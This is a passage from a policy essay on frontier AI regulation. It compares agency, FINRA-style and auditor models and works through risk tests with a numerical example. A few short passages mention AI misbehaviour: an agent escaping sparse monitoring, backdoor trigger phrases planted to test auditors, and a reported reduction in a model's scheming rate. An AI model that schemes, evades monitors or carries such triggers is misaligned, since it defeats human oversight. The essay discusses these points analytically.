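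Money is a smaller obstacle. The NRC spends close to $1 billion a year and recovers most of it from the companies it regulates. Sunstein raises the possibility of charging AI companies too. If an AI commission cost $200 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $40 million. That is about 1% of annual AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a smaller share for those that spend more. Congress should fix the fee in the statute so that a company could not threaten to withhold it.

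Staff will be harder to find. Few people can test a frontier model well, the developers pay them far more than the government can, and the NSA and CAISI already compete for them. Congress could exempt a commission from ordinary civil-service pay rules, as it did for the main financial regulators. But formal independence does not stop staff from leaving, and the NRC has lost nearly 500 professional staff since President Trump took office, according to a figure Broadband Breakfast quoted.

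### Blame for accidents but not for delay

A subtler objection is that an agency whose only job is safety will tend to refuse too often. Its members would face angry hearings if they approved a model that helped somebody make a pathogen. If they held back a model that would have led to a cancer drug six months sooner, the patients who died in the meantime would never know the drug had been delayed. Critics say the NRC became too cautious in this way, and in 2024 Congress told it to recognise the benefits of nuclear power in its mission statement. But the NRC is only partly to blame for how few reactors the country has built. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

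Sunstein would have Congress require his commission to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. This need not recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict, because a regulator can count a model's benefits without having to increase its sales, just as a judge can consider a company's losses without working for the company. Congress could also make the commission publish an estimate of the benefits users would lose from each long delay, so that those losses were counted even if nobody could identify the people affected.

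The bias may also be weaker in AI than in medicine or nuclear power, because a frontier developer loses revenue every week that a model is delayed and has the money to complain loudly. But developers would defend some benefits much more strongly than others. OpenAI would fight hard for a popular coding assistant, and probably less hard for a tool that helped a few thousand people with a rare disease.

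### A commission to design the institution first

Baird wants Congress to settle these questions before it chooses an agency. She proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, independent experts and people from companies and public-interest groups, which would have six months to make its first report. It would work out what government must be able to do, what developers and the businesses that deploy AI should be responsible for, how information about risks should reach regulators and allies, and which international agreements matter most. She would immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies.

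Her best precedent is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. It reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had passed a law creating a Director of National Intelligence, one of the commission's main recommendations. But the commission took about 20 months to report. Congress has also already tried a commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. It began work in 2019 and published its final report in March 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

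Six months would therefore be fast. If Congress set up Baird's commission in January 2027, its first report would arrive that July. One of the three bills already before Congress could become law sooner if President Trump would sign it. If he would not, a design commission makes more sense, because legislators would have until 2029 to agree on an institution. A commission also suits the question that *Slaughter* has reopened, which is how to design an agency if Congress cannot protect its commissioners from the president. Congress wrote most of its agency statutes assuming it could, and it has had less than six months to consider alternatives.

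## The case for an industry-funded standards body and private auditors

After *Slaughter*, Congress can do little to protect the heads of a federal agency from dismissal by the president. One attraction of having the AI industry fund its own regulator is that presidents don't appoint or dismiss the staff of private organisations. Another is that a private body could ignore civil-service salary scales. The precedent most proponents have in mind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

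### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a non-profit company. Its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members. The alternative was to hire enough federal inspectors to watch thousands of small firms. Membership is formally voluntary, but federal law bars nearly all firms from trading securities with the public unless they join. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, and their fees provide most of its income of more than $1 billion a year.

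FINRA writes rules, examines firms and brings disciplinary cases. It can fine a firm, bar a broker from the industry or expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA keeps the fines, which could tempt it to impose more. Because of this risk, its board votes each year on how to use the money, as it did at the March meeting reported in FINRA (2026).

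The SEC supervises FINRA, which must file its rule changes with the commission. The SEC puts most of them out for public comment and can reject them. Fee changes are an exception, and one that FINRA filed in April took effect on receipt, according to an SEC notice (2026).

Public members are always the largest group on FINRA's board. Of its 22 to 25 members, ten come from the industry, one is the chief executive and the rest represent the public, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). This arrangement goes back to a scandal on the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 two economists showed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high. The SEC found in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, which owned Nasdaq, had supervised the market poorly and let dealers influence its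 regulatory work. Its settlement with the SEC required it to give the public substantial representation.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff decide which cases to bring. These arguments are reasonable for brokers, but the request is a warning for AI that an industry can ask for its majority back once people have forgotten the scandal. Congress could prevent this by writing the public majority into the statute.

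### Alpine Securities and the need for public review

In 2023 FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that it accused of charging customers abusive fees and then violating an order to stop. FINRA used a fast procedure that would let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. Alpine sued, relying on the principle that Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency stays in charge.

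In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would destroy the business, so winning an appeal afterwards would be worth little. The court did not restrict FINRA's other powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

A private AI body that stopped a company from releasing its main model could face the same objection. In the safest design, the private body would test models and make recommendations, and a public official would sign any order blocking a model. That official would need to be able to act within hours, because a private body waiting for review is no use in an emergency.

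The public agency should also be able to rewrite the private body's rules. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law behind a horse-racing authority similar to FINRA because the Federal Trade Commission could only approve or reject the authority's rules. Congress amended the law within weeks.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a federally overseen standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be large because large-scale testing requires expensive computing and scarce staff. The system would work in four steps.

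1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security. Developers are consulted on the first tests, but the body later writes its own secret ones.
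4. Once the process has proved itself, a frontier model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The fourth step turns a voluntary review into pre-release approval, and Hassabis does not explain who would decide when the process was ready. The companies funding the body would care a great deal about the timing. A company with the best model might want to wait, while one worried about a cheap Chinese competitor might want the rule at once. The rule would apply only to deployment, so it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

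Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down would normally risk an antitrust case. Courts have protected some self-regulators' rules from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them, and Congress would be wise to protect an AI body explicitly.

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who run rival companies, all praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and a single American-led system that could limit access to dangerous models. That much industry support would make a bill easier to pass. The plan might also suit the established companies, because they would help write the first tests and newcomers would face those tests only after catching up.

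### From the Treasury's plan to the September accord

Within days of Hassabis's essay, reporters learned that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan's supporters hoped to please both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that wanted something more predictable than June's export controls. It was not yet clear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

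The SEC has overseen self-regulators for decades, but it would be an odd supervisor because it has no special knowledge of pathogens or computer security, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. CAISI has relevant expertise but has never supervised a regulator.

In August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order creating a self-regulatory organisation, but that work on it had stalled. The White House has issued no such order since. An executive order could not have made membership compulsory, whereas the law requires brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation.

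What the companies got instead, on 29 September, was a two-page voluntary accord. The signatories were President Trump, Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

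- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees everyone else.

The third layer is weaker than it sounds. The auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. But the company decides what those safeguards are intended to do. If it designed its monitoring to check one in every thousand of an agent's actions, and the monitoring did so, the auditor could approve it even though the agent might easily escape unnoticed.

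The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is how many self-regulatory bodies begin. But the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", creates no supervisor and no penalties. If a company broke its promise, probably the most anyone could do is ask the Federal Trade Commission to treat the promise as deceptive. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, treated it as complete (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

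A small stock exchange has since proposed firmer rules. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), they would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations too, so this one could enforce the rules if the SEC approved them, but a company that disliked them could list its shares on Nasdaq instead.

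### Five problems that FINRA does not solve

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and two colleagues examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They think it could work only if its designers first solve five problems.

The most obvious problem is independence. The companies would be paying for their own evaluation, and even a board with a public majority can drift away from the public interest as its public members acquire new interests. The conflict would be worse than at FINRA, where no single broker provides much of the budget. If six AI companies split the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of it.

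National security is also a harder problem for an AI standards body than for one that oversees stockbrokers, because tests of frontier models could produce secrets that a foreign government would steal to improve its weapons. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could make it an arm of them without their protections, but keeping too far away might leave dangerous abilities unexamined.

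The body would need legitimacy with foreign governments and the public. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not accept an American organisation funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and his colleagues add that people will distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. This second worry is less convincing, because a small group of specialists in biological weapons would probably be bad at labour economics, and other agencies can cover those issues.

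Access to frontier models is scarce and voluntary, and few people know how to test them. A statute could make access mandatory, but it could not create more skilled testers.

The last problem is measurement. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, and the benchmark then no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may change the model the following week.

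Nguyen and his colleagues would deal with the conflict of interest by having separate organisations and funding for standards, shared testing equipment and evaluation. The group that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for the testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

Suppose Anthropic paid for software that simulates a company's network, so that evaluators could see whether an AI agent breaks in. Anthropic would not run the test or have any say in what counted as a pass. This would be much better than letting Anthropic pay the examiner, although the people who build the software could still influence the results. For example, if the software stopped every agent after two hours, evaluators would not learn what an agent could do in two days.

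Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more sceptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, he argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history partly supports him, since its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. But the SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantive complaints, so a public regulator would not necessarily have done better.

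### Competing private regulators

Hassabis wants a single body. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in 2019 that several private regulators should compete. In these "regulatory markets", government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every company must hire one of them and follow its rules. Government checks the results and revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

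Supporters hope that competition between private regulators will produce better methods than a government department would. To stop models from helping people make pathogens, for example, one regulator might require filters on a model's answers, and another might require developers to remove certain biology papers from the training data. If the second method worked better or cost less, developers would switch to it, and the regulator that invented it would make money.

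This approach depends on the government being able to tell good regulators from bad ones. It can count crashes to judge car safety, but there may be no catastrophes to count for years. Until one happened, a careless regulator would have the same clean record as a careful one, and developers would have good reason to hire the careless one because it would be cheaper and quicker.

Legislators have borrowed parts of the idea. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, which did not pass, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. The quality of the certifiers would have mattered a great deal, since a lax one would have given developers legal protection without making anything safer. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license auditors, and Illinois will require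 annual independent audits from 2028.

### What happened to credit ratings

The strongest evidence against auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from the credit-rating agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the grades until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial regulators relied on their grades to limit the risks institutions could take. Many issuers therefore needed a rating, but they could choose which agency provided it. A developer that must hire a licensed auditor of its own choice is in much the same position.

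In the 2000s, Wall Street banks that turned mortgages into securities could take their business to another rating agency if one was too strict. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year.

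Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies rated ordinary corporate bonds more generously, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This is a concern for regulatory markets, because competition can encourage leniency as well as better methods.

The fact that issuers paid for ratings was only part of the problem. The agencies' models also greatly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and many investors made the same mistake with their own money. Corporate bond ratings, which issuers also paid for, held up much better in the crisis than mortgage ratings did. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so Moody's can risk annoying any one of them, whereas a few banks controlled most of the mortgage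 business. Frontier AI looks much more like the mortgage business, since an auditor with only three clients would find it very hard to lose one.

### Auditors assigned by government

Government can instead choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on the companies. The November version of the FRONTIER Act takes the first step by having the government assign evaluators. Good experimental evidence supports this approach, though it comes from factories.

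The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors. Starting in 2009, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was well above. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution.

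The researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not explain the improvement. Auditors may have become honest mainly because they knew someone might check their work. That matters for AI, where checking is harder. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but two good evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Assigning auditors to developers has other problems. A new auditor has to spend weeks learning a developer's systems, and an auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may go easy on it no matter who pays the fee. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, which may not exist yet.

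The system also has to survive lobbying. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's proposal that a public board assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law ordered a study instead. The SEC published the study in 2012 but never set up an assignment system, so issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

If Congress tries assigning auditors to AI developers, it should test whether this works. For the first year or two, each frontier model could have one auditor chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government, working separately. If the chosen auditors kept missing serious problems that the assigned ones found, that would be strong evidence that the conflict of interest was affecting audits. But there may be only a dozen or two such models a year, so the comparison could take a long time to produce a clear result.

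CAISI could test auditors more quickly by giving them models with known hidden flaws, such as a phrase that switches off the safeguards, mixed in with ordinary ones. If an auditor found all 20 flaws in a representative sample, the government could be 95% confident that the auditor would miss no more than about 14% of flaws of that kind. An auditor that found only 12 should lose its licence, or at least some of its work. CAISI would have to keep inventing new flaws, because auditors would soon learn to look for the old ones.

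## How should risks be weighed against benefits? The tests available

Even after an auditor has found every hidden flaw in a model, someone must still decide whether to release it. No frontier model is perfectly safe, so a regulator must decide how much of the remaining risk to accept and how far the model's benefits can justify it. Regulators of ships, chemical plants, railways and power stations have faced this problem for decades and adopted different tests. Five of these tests matter for frontier AI, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

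Suppose a developer has finished a model that would be worth $50 billion to society over the next year, counting everything people gain from it and not just the developer's revenue. If the developer releases it now, there is a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Three more months of safety work would reduce that chance to 0.1%, but the public would lose a quarter of the year's benefits. The regulator can allow the release now, require the safety work first, or refuse the release.

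In the table, B is the benefit, p the probability of the catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. The marginal-risk row also assumes that rivals already offer comparable models, so this one would raise the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points.

| Test | Rule | Decision in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost-benefit | Choose the option with the highest B − pL | Wait: +$27.5 billion, against +$10 billion for release now and 0 for refusal |
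| Fixed risk threshold | Allow only if p is below a set limit, here 1 in 10,000 | Refuse, now and after three months |
| ALARP | Refuse above an upper limit; below it, cut risk until the next cut would cost grossly more than it is worth | Wait, and perhaps keep working; refuse if a limit on mass-casualty accidents applies |
| Marginal risk | Count only the probability the model adds | Release now: +$48 billion |
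| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Refuse |

The people applying these tests agree on every number but disagree about what to count. For example, they disagree about whether benefits can justify extra risk and whether a developer should be held responsible for dangers its rivals have already created.

### Expected costs and benefits

An economist would multiply the loss by its probability and subtract the result from the benefit. Releasing the model now brings $50 billion in benefits, but a 0.4% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $40 billion, which leaves $10 billion. Waiting reduces the benefits to $37.5 billion and the expected loss to $10 billion, which leaves $27.5 billion.

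If the regulator could only allow or refuse the model, it would allow it when B is greater than pL, that is, when p is below B/L. Here the break-even probability is $50 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.5%. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know the exact probability, only whether it is above or below 0.5%.

The calculation can support either delay or immediate release. The three-month delay for safety work costs $12.5 billion in lost benefits but avoids $30 billion in expected losses, so it is worthwhile. If the work would reduce the risk only from 0.4% to 0.3%, it would avoid $10 billion in expected losses at the same cost, and the developer should release the model at once.

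The best argument for this test is that safety competes with other good uses of money and time. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis for this reason, as a guide to how much of its limited resources society wants to spend on reducing deaths. The test also gives some weight to the people a refusal would hurt, whom a safety regulator may otherwise forget.

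A developer's own cost-benefit analysis cannot replace a public one. Suppose a release would bring $50 billion in benefits, $10 billion of it to the developer, but could cause a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The developer can lose at most the $1 trillion that the company is worth, so it would break even at a 1% chance of catastrophe, twice the 0.5% at which the public would. If the chance were 0.8%, the developer would expect to gain $2 billion from a release with an expected net cost to society of $30 billion.

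### What strains the calculation

The calculations so far assume that the regulator decides once, with fixed knowledge. But a regulator can often learn something by waiting, which is valuable even if the model gets no safer. Suppose the 0.4% risk of catastrophe is an average. There is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, which would make the risk 4%, and without the flaw there is no risk. If three months of testing would show whether the flaw exists, the regulator could refuse a flawed model and allow a sound one. The public would then have a 90% chance of gaining $37.5 billion and a 10% chance of gaining nothing, for an average of $33.75 billion, compared with $10 billion from releasing the model now.

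Economists call this extra value an option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in 1974, using the example of building on wild land, which people can postpone but cannot undo. It applies most strongly to AI models with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn from a limited release and pull back if something looks wrong, unless the failure spreads within hours. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a drug is discovered. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore state what it expects to learn and by when. Otherwise, it can keep using the same argument to extend the delay.

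A deeper difficulty is that nobody can look up the 0.4%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

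Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually defend a range. Break-even analysis may then be enough. If experts put the risk of releasing the model between 0.05% and 0.3%, every figure in the range is below 0.5%, so release is better than refusal even though nobody has a best guess. If the range runs from 0.05% to 5%, the analysis can't show which is better. Officials could still get an answer by treating every figure in the range as equally likely, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The decision would then depend on an upper limit that somebody had more or less made up. In the example, a range from zero to 0.8% has an average of 0.4% and supports release, while a range from zero to 1.2% has an average of 0.6% and supports refusal.

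Catastrophes also vary in size. Extreme values of some quantities, such as human height, are so rare that they barely affect the average. Other quantities, such as the death tolls of wars, have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values stay likely enough to matter. Suppose that after the three months' work there is a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion loss, and so on, with each tenfold increase in size ten times less likely. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the death of everyone alive would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, which is the fifth step. An analyst who counted only the first three steps would find that waiting and then releasing the model was worth $7.5 billion. Counting all five would turn that gain into a $12.5 billion loss, and the analyst would refuse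 the model.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved a stronger result in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Each dollar matters more to people as they get poorer, so a fat enough tail can make the expected loss infinite unless the analyst caps the possible loss. The choice of cap may then affect the answer more than the evidence does. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under limited conditions. Even so, an AI regulator should publish its calculations with several different caps, because a conclusion that reverses when the cap changes is unreliable.

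Adding everything up also hides who gains and who loses. Most of the $50 billion might go to users and shareholders in rich countries, while an engineered epidemic would kill many people who had never used the model. Standard cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, not that they actually do so, and no developer could pay for the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

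### How US agencies do the sums

Cost-benefit analysis is already the default for American regulators. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, and the White House budget office (OMB) oversees the process (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The main criterion for an economically significant rule is an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year, according to *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews rules. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) states that agencies should also compare alternatives, including not regulating. It extends the system to independent agencies, so a new AI commission would be covered too.

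The 1993 order covers general rules, not decisions about single products. The Commerce Department would need an analysis for a rule making every frontier developer wait three months, but not for an order stopping one model. The order also applies only as far as the law permits, so Congress can give an AI regulator a different test.

The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, a budget-office document that the Biden administration rewrote in November 2023. Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025) required the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the one from 17 September 2003, which is in force today. The 2023 text had set a discount rate of 2% for future effects, allowed analysts to give more weight to poor people's gains and losses, and recommended a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted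 to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supported updating the old text but had some reservations about the new one.

Under the 2003 version, agencies should use discount rates of 3% and 7%, focus on people in the United States, and report effects abroad separately. The domestic focus could change the decision in the example. Suppose $6 trillion of the $10 trillion loss would fall on other countries and all the benefits would stay at home. If only the remaining $4 trillion is counted, releasing the model now is worth $34 billion and waiting is worth $33.5 billion, so an analyst following the 2003 text would narrowly favour release. An analyst who counted everyone would still favour waiting by $17.5 billion.

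The old circular's guidance on uncertainty is better than its age suggests. It calls for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. In passages that Sunstein quotes, it also says that an agency short of data might consider "deferring the decision", but warns that delay has costs.

President Trump's order also requires an agency that issues a new rule to identify ten for elimination and offset the new rule's costs, whatever its benefits. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) makes the same criticism of a similar order from his first term. A testing rule that cost developers $200 million a year and avoided $10 billion in expected losses would pass a cost-benefit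 test, but the Commerce Department would still have to find $200 million of savings elsewhere. The order exempts rules that concern national security, which gives the department a reason to describe AI safety as a national security matter.

### A fixed limit on risk

Regulators in several dangerous industries instead set a risk threshold in advance and refuse any activity above it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the example's model is forty times too risky today and would still be ten times too risky after three months. The developer could reapply once it had reduced the risk to the limit.

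Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the fullest case for setting limits on risk in advance. Once companies have estimated a risk, they have strong reasons to decide it is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. A regulator can also apply the same limit to cyberattacks and pathogens, so that developers don't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. And because the regulator specifies only the result, developers can look for the cheapest way to achieve it.

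According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have set limits on acceptable risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or (rarely) doing a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The limits vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British safety officials treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances. Swiss officials set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter.

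A limit also means little until the regulator says what it covers. American officials once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the overall standard. But if an AI regulator allowed each model a 1-in-10,000 risk and developers released twenty models a year, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 500. Koessler and colleagues point out that the period matters too, since a twelve-month window would fit the business year but miss a biological weapon that took several years to build.

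A plain threshold also doesn't depend on how useful a model is, so a tool that might find new antibiotics would face the same limit as one that writes advertisements. The regulator could set a looser limit for more valuable models, although that would be a form of cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators have tried this. They estimated from aviation how much benefit society seems to require for each expected death, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model made it.

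The most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit rewards whoever produces the lowest one. Koessler and colleagues therefore don't want a risk threshold to decide releases by itself. They would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A regulator might accept at most a 1-in-10,000 risk of a biological attack, then work out how much help with pathogens a model could give before exceeding that limit. Testers would check whether a model could give that much help, which is easier to measure than the risk. If it could, the developer would need stronger safeguards.

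Later work has mostly built on this advice. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which Schuett also co-wrote, proposes several bands of expected harm and would have companies specify in advance what they will do in each. Companies have been slow to adopt anything so definite. Every developer scored below 25% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) on whether outsiders could verify the risk it was willing to tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

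### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. British regulators address this with two limits. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, describes three regions of risk. Above the upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one it is broadly acceptable. In between, people may run a risk only if they have made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means they must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

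The usual limits are annual chances of death for one person. Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives them as follows.

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE took the worker limit from the risks that miners, quarrymen, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. Risktec considers this limit lenient for the oil and gas industry. The framework grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries after a consultation that drew over 150 responses.

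To apply these limits to the example, the regulator has to convert a catastrophe into a risk to one person. At $13 million a life, a $10 trillion loss equals about 770,000 deaths. If they all happened in the United States, releasing the model now would give the average resident a 1-in-110,000 chance of dying, and waiting would reduce it to 1 in 440,000. Both risks are in the middle region. The three months of work costs $12.5 billion and avoids $30 billion in expected losses, so the developer must do it.

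ALARP may require a developer to go further than cost-benefit analysis would. Suppose another three months would cost a further $12.5 billion and halve the remaining risk to 0.05%, avoiding $5 billion in expected losses. The cost is two and a half times the benefit, so a cost-benefit analyst would tell the developer to stop. A regulator who considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it reached three times the benefit would tell it to continue. HSE has never fixed the ratio, though evidence to the Sizewell inquiry suggested about 2 for low risks to the public, rising to about 10 for high ones.

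This calculation also helps the developer, because it counts what users lose by waiting. British law has traditionally counted only the operator's own sacrifice in money, time and trouble. A developer that earned $10 billion of the model's $50 billion a year would lose only $2.5 billion from another three months, so the work would no longer look expensive. ALARP is stricter than cost-benefit analysis partly because it excludes users' losses.

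The verdict changes if the regulator considers how many people could die at once. British officials' limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year. The model would fail that test both now and after three months, because this catastrophe would kill hundreds of times as many. For frontier AI, a limit on mass-casualty events is therefore much more relevant than a limit on one person's risk, since averaging across a whole population makes a rare disaster look small.

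ALARP's main advantage is that it makes the developer keep looking for ways to reduce risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported reducing a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. An ALARP regulator would ask OpenAI to show that getting well below 1% would be grossly expensive. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the standard vague and say it encourages harmful caution and slows innovation. HSE expects employers to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, so ALARP may also miss a frontier model's most worrying ability if nobody foresaw it.

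### Marginal risk

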